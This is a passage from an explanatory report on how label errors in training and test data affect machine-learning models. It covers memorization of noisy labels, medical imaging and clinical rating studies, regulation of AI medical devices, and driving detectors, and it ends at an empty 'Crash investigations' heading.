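Missing labels do less harm when annotators miss objects at random. If they miss 30% of objects regardless of appearance, the detector behaves roughly like the model in the first table and is still fairly confident about clear cases. But annotators mostly miss objects that are small or partly hidden. If they miss 60% of distant pedestrians, a well-fitted detector gives even an obvious distant pedestrian a probability of only 40%. This may help explain why detectors trained on KITTI's original labels did so badly when Penquitt and colleagues scored them on more complete ones.

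Researchers know less about the effect of boxes in slightly wrong positions. Justo Miro and colleagues suggest that position errors in training boxes could reduce real-world performance about as much as the same errors reduced a detector's test score, but they did not train a detector to test this. Random position errors should partly cancel over many examples, but if annotators consistently put fast cars' boxes too far forward, the detector should learn to do the same.

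### Memorization late in training

So far the model has matched only the average label of similar images. A large neural network can also learn each training image's individual label, even when that label is wrong. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many mislabeled images, but later it reproduced their wrong labels.

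Liu and colleagues explain this by the size of the corrections. For each image, the training program makes a correction proportional to the gap between the model's output and the label. Suppose that 100 similar films all show a pneumothorax, and annotators have labeled 80 of them positive and 20 negative. The table shows the total correction in each direction as the model's output rises:

| Model's output for all 100 films | Upward, from 80 right labels | Downward, from 20 wrong labels |
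|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| 70% | 80 × 0.3 = 24 | 20 × 0.7 = 14 |
| 80% | 80 × 0.2 = 16 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |

At first the correct labels have more influence on the model because there are more of them. The corrections cancel when the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, the value the formula gives for a = 0.2. A model that cannot tell the films apart stops there, but a large network can distinguish them by irrelevant details, such as a marker in the corner of a film. At 80%, each wrongly labeled film produces a correction four times as large as a correctly labeled one, so the network starts to learn the 20 wrongly labeled films as exceptions. It may then give the wrong answer for new films that share those details.

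Deep networks do this, and Liu and colleagues prove that a simple linear model does too when each example has nearly as many input values as there are examples.

Early stopping, a remedy that ends training before the network memorizes the wrong labels, isn't always the best choice. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes early learning followed by memorization as common. But in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks learned to distinguish cats from dogs with some of the labels randomized, and the two larger sizes of the deeper networks made the fewest test errors only after they had fitted all the random labels. A network can apparently memorize wrong labels without misclassifying many new images as a result, at least when the errors are random.

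### The case for robustness, and human errors

Researchers have long disagreed about how much label noise matters in practice. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) made the best-known case that it matters little. They trained networks on correctly labeled images mixed with randomly labeled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognized 91% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection. With ten for every correct one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 85%.

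If an image has one reliable label and 100 random labels that fall evenly on ten digits, the correct digit gets 11 of the 101 labels and every other digit gets ten. Over enough images, the random variation averages out and the correct digit's small surplus remains.

The result depends on conditions that real datasets often fail to meet. The correct label must remain the most common one. When Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more likely than others, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. The wrong labels they added also never depended on the image. And they kept every correct label, whereas an annotator's mistake replaces one. They found that losing correct labels did more damage than adding wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random labels outnumbered them ten to one,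 and 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one. A hospital with 300 cases of a rare disease cannot offset noise by adding correct labels.

Errors made by people are harder on a model. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, workers on Mechanical Turk labeled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 three times each, for three cents per ten images. The researchers then created artificial labels in which each class turned into each other class just as often as in the workers' labels, but with the errors falling on random images of the class. They trained the same network on both and scored it on clean test labels. The last column follows from the differences that they report:

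| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with workers' errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | – | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Artificial errors in 9% of the labels lowered the test score by less than one percentage point, while the same number of human errors lowered it by about five. The researchers also found that the network memorized human errors more easily, which they attribute to people making mistakes mostly on ambiguous or misleading images. When many similar images share an error, the network learns it as it would a real pattern.

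The last row is worse than what a developer would face, because the researchers deliberately picked the wrong answers. The gap also nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Human errors in 40% of the labels reduced accuracy there from 76.7% to 55.5%, and the artificial errors reduced it to 56.7%.

### Real and artificial noise in medical classification

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared standard training with ten methods designed for noisy labels, using seven medical datasets. One dataset, PathMNIST, contains about 90,000 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The researchers replaced some of its labels, either with random classes or with classes that the image resembled. For the second kind, they trained a separate model on images with clean labels and drew each wrong label from the classes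 that were plausible according to its predictions.

The table shows the accuracy of models trained with standard training and tested against clean labels. An epoch is one pass through the training images. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy at the best epoch, and the second is the average over the last five epochs.

| Share of labels wrong | Random errors | Image-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|
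| 20% | 94.4% / 84.0% | 93.3% / 86.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% / 52.3% | 76.6% / 56.5% |
| 90% | 13.4% / 10.2% | 20.8% / 15.1% |

With random errors, accuracy at the best epoch was almost as high when half the labels were wrong as when a fifth were, much as Rolnick and colleagues would have predicted. With image-dependent errors, accuracy was 17 points lower, probably because the most plausible wrong class was then nearly as common as the right one. When 90% of the labels were wrong, training failed even with random errors. If those errors are spread evenly over eight wrong classes, each wrong class gets about 11% of the labels and the right class gets 10%, so the right label is no longer the most common.

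The second figures show memorization. With half the labels wrong at random, the network lost more than 40 points between its best epoch and its last epochs. The same network could therefore look robust or useless, depending on which results a reader sees.

Ma and colleagues did not add label errors to three of the datasets. One of these was DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs from community screening. Local health workers had graded diabetic eye disease in the photographs on a five-point scale, and experts later agreed on reference grades. Standard training on 1,600 photographs with the health workers' grades reached 61.5% at its best epoch but fell to 46.4% by the end. The researchers did not train a model on the experts' grades for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall from 100% comes from label noise and how much from the difficulty of the task. Some of the fall after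 the best epoch may also be ordinary overfitting to a small dataset.

Methods that did well with artificial noise often failed with real noise. DivideMix, which sets aside suspicious labels and replaces them with the model's predictions, scored 82.4% at the end of training on PathMNIST when half the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image. Standard training scored 56.5%. On CheXpert, whose labels were mined from reports, DivideMix scored 21.2% and standard training 37.1%. Even noise designed to imitate human mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work with a hospital's labels.

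### Real noise in medical outlines

The second benchmark's results are more reassuring. In *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline structures in six datasets, including lung CT scans, retinal photographs and prostate tissue. They divided each dataset among three to five simulated or real sites and used federated training, in which the sites train a shared model without exchanging images.

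In five of the datasets, several people or specialists had outlined the same images. A clean label was an outline that combined all of them, and a noisy label was the outline of one, chosen at random. In the sixth, called MMIA, the noisy outlines came from software and the clean ones from experts. The researchers scored the models on clean outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 to 100 here. The results for the standard federated method are:

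| Dataset | All labels clean | Half noisy at every site | Some sites entirely noisy | All labels noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 56.4 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 49.5 |
| Retina | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| Prostate tissue | 32.1 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 30.6 |
| Mouse tumors | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| MRI, several annotators | 81.2 | 80.5 | 77.4 | 74.8 |
| MRI, software outlines (MMIA) | 68.3 | 61.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
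| Average | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |

Making half the labels noisy at every site lowered the test score by one point on average, and nearly all of that drop came from MMIA. Making all of them noisy lowered it by about five points. The losses were small partly because some annotators draw an edge slightly too far in and others slightly too far out, and these errors partly cancel. When software repeats the same mistake on every scan, the errors don't cancel, which may be why partial noise lowered MMIA's score but barely affected the others.

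The effect also depended on how the noise was distributed. For the lung scans, noisy labels at two of the four sites lowered the test score by 3.8 points, although they made up only 29% of the data, while noise in half the labels at every site did not lower it. The researchers had divided these scans by scanner manufacturer. Perhaps the model could connect the noisy outlines with the look of one manufacturer's images, which would make the noise image-dependent.

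The benchmark probably understates the harm, because the clean outlines in those five datasets combine the work of the same annotators who made the noisy ones. If most of them overlooked a nodule, both the noisy and the clean labels would usually lack it, and missing it would not lower the model's score. Bujotzek and colleagues also found much weaker agreement on the prostate tissue than on the other images and advise interpreting the prostate results with caution.

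The two benchmarks are consistent with each other and with the older finding. Networks tolerate many inconsistent errors but far fewer that repeat the same mistake. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the errors harm a model. A developer also needs to know whether the errors concentrate on particular images, classes or sites, as the omissions found in both medical and driving data usually do.

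### Wrong labels in the test set

Shared errors are also the most troublesome kind in a test set. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, but the reference standard marks only 80 of them and nobody who is healthy. A perfect model flags all 100 ill patients and appears to raise 20 false alarms. A model that has learned the same omissions flags only the 80 marked patients and appears perfect. A third model also misses 20 ill patients, but a random 20, so it finds 64 of the marked patients and 16 of the unmarked ones:

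| Model | Ill patients found | Apparent false alarms | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Repeats the reference's omissions | 80 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Misses a random 20 | 80 | 16 | 80% | 80% |

The second and third models are equally good at finding ill patients, yet one looks perfect and the other mediocre. The second also scores higher than the perfect model. Adding more patients labeled by the same process would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Random errors in the test labels, by contrast, usually only shrink the gap between two models.

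Training and test labels often have the same kinds of omissions, so a developer may well end up with the second model. If the developer then improves it to find the 20 overlooked patients, its score will fall, and the developer may undo the improvement.

Wrong labels can also mislead developers before the final test. Developers normally use a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, and its labels are often as noisy as the training labels. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on CheXpert. The best epoch of standard training reached 43.1% on the radiologists' test labels, but the epoch that scored best on the noisy validation labels reached only 34.3% on the test labels. The last five epochs averaged 37.1%, so the developer would have done better to ignore the validation set and train to the end.

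## Consequences for medical AI in use

Label noise can affect a patient through the software's output or through its test score. A model trained on X-rays whose labels miss pneumothoraces understates the risk for the next patient, and a test set with the same omissions makes the model look good enough to buy. Researchers have found that models trained on different doctors' labels give conflicting results, and they have measured how much test scores change with the reference standard. But the studies below tested research models on stored data, so it is an inference that doctors rely on wrong outputs and patients come to harm.

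### Eleven consultants and eleven models

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained on the labels of different intensive-care doctors. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale, from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable circulation). Each record contained six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline. The consultants' agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.383.

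The researchers trained one model per consultant and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half of the records came from a patient's last hour before leaving intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before dying there. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 (no better than chance) to 0.48. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267).

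The ratings of two consultants show how a doctor's habits carry over to a model:

| | Rated C | Rated E |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant 2, Glasgow records | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Consultant 2's model, Bern records | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Consultant 8, Glasgow records | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Consultant 8's model, Bern records | 12.5% | 1.5% |

Consultant 8 gave the worst rating to one record in 60. The model trained on those ratings gave the worst rating to about 39 of the 2,600 Bern records, although 1,300 of the 2,600 came from patients within an hour of death. Consultant 2's model gave it to about 290. Both models predicted their own consultant's ratings comparatively well, so careless rating probably doesn't explain the difference.

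A majority vote of all eleven consultants did not help. The model trained on it was right for 25.4% of the Bern records, counting A as the right answer for patients who left alive and E for those who died. The researchers then limited the vote to consultants whose ratings were "learnable", meaning that a model trained on some of a consultant's ratings could predict the others with an F1 score above 0.7. The model trained on this vote was right for 43.8%.

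Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking learnability before forming a consensus, but the evidence for this advice is weak. Answering "A" every time would have scored 50%. Ratings of B, C and D always counted as wrong, so the test favored consultants who used the ends of the scale, and the models that recognized the most discharges came from two of the three most learnable consultants. When the researchers combined five hourly readings per patient and used more lenient cut-offs, the selective vote did only slightly better than the full vote. Under those cut-offs, more learnable ratings tended to produce worse models (correlation −0.51). Ratings can also be learnable without being good, since a consultant who rated every patient "A" would be perfectly predictable.

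The evidence that the models conflict is stronger than the evidence for the remedy, but the causes of the conflict are uncertain. A model trained on 60 records can change a lot when a few labels change. The study also did not measure how consistently each consultant would rate the same record twice, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in each consultant's ratings rather than from differences between consultants. Whatever the cause, a hospital using such a model would get different advice about which patients are ready to leave intensive care depending on whose ratings the developer used.

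### The same label at different hospitals

Chest X-ray models often lose accuracy at a new hospital. The patients or the X-ray machines may differ, or the two hospitals may use the same label for different things.

Suppose two hospitals have identical sets of 1,000 X-rays, including 100 with a large pleural effusion and 100 with a trace of fluid. Doctors at one hospital report both, while doctors at the other report only large effusions. A model that has perfectly learned the broader definition flags 200 films. Against the narrower labels, its sensitivity is 100% but its positive predictive value is only 50%. A model that has perfectly learned the narrower definition finds only half of the cases under the broader one. Each model is less accurate when tested against the other hospital's labels, even though the films are the same.

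A difference in patients can lower a score just as much. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* tested models across collections. In its data, 10.3% of the CheXpert films were labeled "pneumothorax", compared with 0.23% of the PadChest films. If a model finds 80% of real cases and falsely flags 5% of the other films in both collections, its positive predictive value is 65% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower one.

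In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) tried to determine which explanation matters most. They trained models on each of four large public collections, with more than 200,000 X-rays in total, and tested them on the others. They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, which does not fall just because a disease is rarer.

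Results varied by finding. Models for an enlarged heart, edema and effusion worked well across collections. Models for "infiltration" did worst. The researchers describe the infiltration results as inverted between the NIH collection and PadChest, apparently because films that a model trained on one collection rated as likely positive tended to be labeled negative in the other. For pneumonia, the model trained on the NIH labels did poorly, and models trained on other collections did poorly on the NIH labels but well elsewhere.

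Cohen and colleagues conclude that differences in what the labels mean from one collection to another matter more than differences in the images. The pneumonia result supports this, because models had no such trouble with effusion on the NIH images. If the main problem were the machines or the patients, models should have done worse on most findings. The argument is weaker for small findings such as nodules, because poorer image quality can hide a nodule without hiding an enlarged heart, and the researchers had shrunk every film to 224 by 224 pixels.

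The images also differ between collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that could identify almost perfectly which collection an X-ray came from. Such a model may rely on text markers or on the way a hospital processes its images. A diagnostic model could learn to rely on the same differences, though this result doesn't prove that they affect diagnosis.

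Two models can score well on each collection and still disagree about a patient. When Cohen and colleagues trained models on the same data from different random starting points, kappa between the models was 0.75 to 0.86. Models trained on different collections agreed poorly on uncommon labels, and some pairs disagreed even though both models scored well. The researchers also trained a single network with a separate output for each finding in each collection, and penalized it for treating the same finding differently across collections. The outputs for masses, nodules, fibrosis, lung lesions and pleural thickening still did not merge.

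Cohen and colleagues advise against fixing the problem by retraining the software on the new hospital's own X-rays, because the model may just learn local labeling habits. If the hospital's doctors rarely report traces of fluid, a retrained model will stop flagging them. Its score against the local labels will rise, whether or not the patients with traces of fluid needed attention. They suggest naming each output after the data that defined it, for example "NIH pneumonia", so that doctors know whose definition the model uses.

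They also doubt that better report-reading software would solve the problem, since doctors differ in what they consider worth reporting. That seems too pessimistic. When radiologists disputed a label in the later audit of CheXpert, the written report usually matched their reading, so at least some of the differences between collections are probably extraction errors that better software could avoid.

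### Scores when the right answer is uncertain

A reference standard can be unstable even within one dataset. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines the task of identifying 419 skin conditions from photographs. Dermatologists gave ranked lists of possible diagnoses, which the usual scoring method combines into one reference label. A condition gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third place, and the condition with the most points becomes the label.

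One lesion from the study shows how fragile such a label can be. Six dermatologists ranked it, and the leading candidates were hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If tied conditions each get the full points for their place, the totals are:

| Dermatologist | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
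| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Total | 3.50 | 3.33 |

The reference label is hemangioma. Without dermatologist 3 or dermatologist 6, it would be melanoma, by 2.83 points to 2.50.

The study compares two models that each suggested three conditions for this lesion. Both included hemangioma, so the usual method counts both as right, but only one included melanoma. To account for doubt about the diagnosis, Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate 1,000 plausible rankings from the dermatologists' answers, and checked how often the top condition was among each model's three suggestions. The model that included melanoma was right at least 99% of the time. The other was right 70% or 52% of the time, depending on which of two statistical models generated the rankings.

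At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had a significantly uncertain label. At a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, a model's accuracy over the whole test set varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favorable rankings. The usual method typically gave a higher accuracy than the new one and did not show this spread. When a model's three suggestions had to match the three most plausible conditions, accuracy was far lower and the order of the four models changed. A developer could therefore choose a different model depending on how the test treats doubtful cases.

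Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left it high for many cases. This is a problem for safety testing, because developers often report accuracy on high-risk cases separately, and the lesion in the table counts as high-risk only if it is a melanoma. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. Having more annotators look at the same photographs would therefore not settle many of these cases.

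An uncertain reference also makes it harder to tell a good doctor from a bad one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may then score no better than someone who labels at random. Suppose that experts must choose between two diagnoses, and that the majority of three experts sets the reference. A fourth expert then takes the test, as does someone who tosses a coin:

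| Share of experts who favor the more popular diagnosis | Fourth expert's expected score | Coin tosser's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Results from another dermatology model fit this pattern. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, measured how often the reference diagnosis was among the top three answers of their model and of dermatologists, in two groups of patients:

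| Reference panel | Group 1: model | Group 1: dermatologists | Group 2: model | Group 2: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two of three agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| All three disagreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

When the panel agreed, the dermatologists led the model by 10 points in one group and 23 in the other. When the panel disagreed completely, their lead disappeared in the first group and shrank to 11 points in the second. Doctors may lose their advantage on hard cases, or the reference labels may be too unreliable to show it. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a claim that software performs as well as dermatologists is more convincing if it holds for the cases on which the panel agreed.

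### Noisy training labels and radiologist-level results

A model trained on noisy labels can still perform well. In the Google project that Steiner and Shetty describe, software extracted labels from reports for more than 560,000 chest X-rays. Radiologists looked at about 37,000 other training images, or roughly 6% of the total. The models detected pneumothorax, fractures, nodules or masses, and cloudy areas in the lungs. On thousands of test images that the project's panels had adjudicated, they performed about as well as individual radiologists on all four findings and in both collections.

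This is good evidence that a developer can use cheap labels for most of the training data. The test labels were much better than the training labels, so the models could not have achieved their scores by repeating extraction errors. The result also fits the finding that networks can learn well despite many inconsistent label errors.

But the project had advantages that many others lack. The team chose findings that a doctor can assess from the X-ray alone, which excludes pneumonia as a diagnosis. It also used adjudicated labels for the images used to tune the models, which avoided the problem of noisy validation labels. Steiner and Shetty don't report results without the 37,000 reviewed images, so it is unclear how much those images contributed to the models' performance.

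Matching radiologists is also a modest standard for hard cases. Individual radiologists missed almost half of the pneumothoraces in the images from Indian hospitals, so a model that matched them could miss as many. The model often found things that radiologists consistently missed, and vice versa. A radiologist working with the model might therefore do better than either alone, but this study did not test that.

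### Tracing a failure back to the labels

It would be hard to show that a wrong label harmed a particular patient. If software in a hospital misses a small pneumothorax, the cause could be missing labels in its training data, a blurred image, too few similar training examples, or an alarm threshold that is too high. To identify labels as the cause, the manufacturer would have to correct them, retrain the model, and check whether it now finds the pneumothorax. An outside investigator usually can't do this without the training data.

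The effect of a software error also depends on how the doctor responds. Doctors may notice what the software missed if they read the X-ray independently, but they may look less carefully if they trust a negative result. The intensive-care study measured conflicting model outputs, not changes in treatment, so its results don't show how many patients would have left intensive care too early or stayed too long.

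### What regulators ask about reference labels

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that the information supplied with a device describe the "criteria/expertise used for determining clinical reference standard" for both the development data and the test data. It also recommends that manufacturers give the source and size of each dataset, report performance with confidence intervals, and break the results down by patient group, site and equipment.

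With such information, a hospital could tell whether a device was tested against one reader or a panel. However, "majority vote of three radiologists" does not show how often the three disagreed. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't either, because it reflects the limited number of patients and is calculated as if every reference label were correct. In the dermatology study, the four-point spread came from doubts about the labels alone. Results by site help detect a loss of accuracy, but if each site made its own labels, a difference between sites may come from the labels rather than the device.

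The draft is not binding, and its pages are marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance agenda.

European law is stricter on paper. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage annotation and labeling properly, and it requires training, validation and test data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". It sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of annotators. The phrase "free of errors" also has no clear meaning for the lesion that could be a hemangioma or a melanoma, since experts can't tell which it is from the photograph.

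Article 10 does not yet bind medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's summary of the political agreement to amend the Act, explains that most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an independent body must assess them. The amendment keeps them in that category but postpones their obligations from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. It also allows the European Commission to limit requirements that duplicate those of medical-device law. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives July 27, 2026 as the date the amendment took effect.

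Even the 2028 date may not hold, because the EU is also revising its medical-device law. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that under the Commission's proposal, the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 10, would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December. The German testing association TÜV-Verband has warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such checks, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them.

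## Consequences for automated driving

A missing box in a training image can lead to a crash only if the detector learns from the error and then overlooks somebody on a real road for long enough that the car brakes too late. Researchers have studied each step, but nobody seems to have corrected a driving dataset, retrained a system on it and counted the collisions.

### From a wrong box to late braking

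Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a typical driving system for a simulator. It repeats four steps many times a second:

1. A detector turns lidar points into boxes and drops any with a confidence below 0.3.
2. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and calculates each object's speed from its last two positions. It passes an object on only after four consecutive frames.
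3. A planner chooses the points that the car should drive through.
4. A controller turns those points into steering and speed commands.

Missing labels affect the first step because they lower the detector's confidence. If annotators missed 60% of distant pedestrians, a distant figure that is 70% likely to be a pedestrian gets a confidence of only 28%, and the detector drops it.

The tracker makes these misses more dangerous. Suppose a woman steps into the road, the detector detects her in 90% of frames, and misses are independent from frame to frame. At 20 frames a second, the tracker needs about 0.26 seconds on average to collect four detections in a row, compared with 0.84 seconds if the detection rate is only 60%. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 8 meters in the extra time. A car that would have stopped right in front of her, braking hard at 7 m/s², instead hits her at about 38 km/h.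 Real misses depend on what a person looks like, so they tend to come in runs, and the delay could be longer.

Misplaced boxes cause errors in the second step. If the detector's boxes shift by 10 centimeters between two frames, the speed estimate is off by 2 meters per second. A constant shift affects the distance estimate but not the speed estimate. A detector that learns the forward shift that Justo Miro and colleagues found in Argoverse 2 will overestimate the gap to a car ahead in the same lane, which is dangerous, and underestimate the gap to an oncoming car, which is safer.

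*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes newer systems that still learn to draw boxes as a step toward planning from those that plan without boxes. Systems that don't use boxes can't inherit errors in them, though their other training data may also be wrong.

### Why average precision misses the most dangerous errors

AP gives every object of a class the same weight, wherever it is. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) illustrates this with an image of four vehicles: a car directly ahead, an oncoming truck and two distant cars. A detector that finds two of them has a sensitivity of 50%, whether it misses the two distant cars or the car ahead and the truck, which the driver most needs to notice.

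*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) removed five vehicles from each scene, chosen by distance or speed. The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines AP with measures of how well the boxes fit, stayed about the same whichever vehicles were missing. A score based on how the omissions changed a planner's output was worse when the missing vehicles were near or fast.

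AP is still a reasonable guide to a detector's overall quality. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 36 simulated routes and compared their scores with the number of collisions. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison from their own earlier simulations. The table gives the strength of the correlation with collisions, where 1 is perfect:

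| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Score adjusted for safety | 0.955 | 0.925 |
| Change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |

The first team's adjusted score gives nearby objects more weight. The second team's is higher for boxes that fully cover the side of an object facing the car and don't place the object too far away. AP probably predicts collisions well because a poor detector also misses more nearby objects. It is less useful for choosing between two similar detectors when one has learned to overlook a dangerous group of objects. Schreier and colleagues also took their reference boxes from the simulator, which provides exact object positions, so AP may predict collisions less well when people made the test labels.

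A training experiment by Liao, Cheng and colleagues shows how much the near side of a box can matter. They changed the penalty for badly placed boxes in SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans a path. For a four-meter-long car centered 10 meters ahead, one version weighted the near edge 2.25 times as heavily as the far edge, and another weighted it about five times as heavily. On recorded drives from nuScenes, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.086% in the first version and 0.078% in the second. But the nuScenes Detection Score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.7 and 51.5, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the versions with lower collision rates. The experiment changed the penalty, not the labels, and no car drove the planned paths, so it is only indirect evidence about annotators' mistakes.

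### A detector retrained on corrected boxes

Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, did correct the labels. They used KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 frames from KITTI, and merged its cars and vans into one class. The creators of the set had converted KITTI's three-dimensional boxes into flat ones, which may explain why some boxes enclose parts of a vehicle that are hidden from view. Chan and colleagues produced three new sets of labels by hand:

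- The pruned labels are the original ones without boxes that contain no vehicle, contain only a completely hidden one, or duplicate a better box.
- The strict labels follow fixed rules. Every vehicle with more than 20% of one side visible gets a box, which must be at least 15 pixels wide and tall and fit the visible part to within 3 pixels.
- The full labels include every vehicle that the annotator could identify.

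The original set had 7,459 boxes, the pruned set 6,829, the strict set 7,756 and the full set 9,530. The paper reports 612 incorrect boxes in the original set, or 8.2%, although subtracting the pruned total from the original total gives 630.

The researchers then trained three detectors on each set: Faster R-CNN; YOLOv5, a faster one-stage detector; and DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The table shows AP at an overlap of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each cell gives the score on the strict test labels, then the score on the full ones.

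| Training labels | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6 / 80.9 | 72.8 / 75.3 | 60.5 / 64.6 |
| Pruned | 77.9 / 79.6 | 75.0 / 77.6 | 57.5 / 60.7 |
| Strict | 83.3 / 82.5 | 79.7 / 75.3 | 67.8 / 66.4 |
| Full | 84.4 / 85.3 | 81.4 / 84.4 | 75.2 / 75.5 |

All three detectors did best with the full labels. The paper reports gains of up to 9%, which matches YOLOv5's 9.1 points on the full test labels, but DETR gained as much as 14.7 points. The YOLOv5 figure is also doubtful because its published results for the original and strict training labels are identical on three of the four test sets, which looks like a copying error. YOLOv5's gain of 8.6 points on the strict test labels doesn't depend on the repeated numbers.

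Removing wrong boxes without adding missing ones had mixed results. YOLOv5 improved by about two points, Faster R-CNN lost one or two, and DETR lost three or four on every test set. Chan and colleagues suggest that DETR did worse either because it needs a lot of data and had fewer boxes to train on, or because the wrong boxes had helped it generalize. Chance is another possibility, because they trained each detector only once on each set.

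The test labels also affected the scores. When detectors trained on the original labels were tested on both sets of test labels, the same detectors scored 6 to 8 points higher on the pruned set than on the original one, because they no longer lost points for missing vehicles that were labeled but not there.

The study is good evidence that label quality affects detectors, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The dataset is small and has no pedestrians. The authors made the new labels themselves and consider about 10% of them open to interpretation. The permitted 3-pixel error can increase the area of a 15-pixel box by 44%. The authors also used the same rules to label the training and test images, which favors detectors trained on those labels. On the original test labels, the full training labels raised DETR's score by only 4 points and lowered Faster R-CNN's by 2.

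Much of the gain may also come from having more training boxes, since the full labels added 40%. The strict labels added only 2% and improved Faster R-CNN and DETR by less than two points on the full test labels.

### Newer experiments on lidar and planning

There is less research on label errors in other parts of a driving system. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) tests networks that assign a class to every lidar point, after replacing some labels at random. As the paper acknowledges, real annotators are more likely to confuse similar classes, such as trucks and buses, so the test probably understates the harm.

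*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines whether simulated crashes happen because a system overlooks another road user or because it plans badly. In 95.9% of crashes by the driving system DiffusionDrive and 95.8% of those by SparseDrive, the detector had found the other road user at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 meters. Adding missing boxes to the training data would therefore have prevented few of these crashes. Better-placed boxes might have prevented more, because a detector can find a car but misjudge its position.

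### Crash investigations

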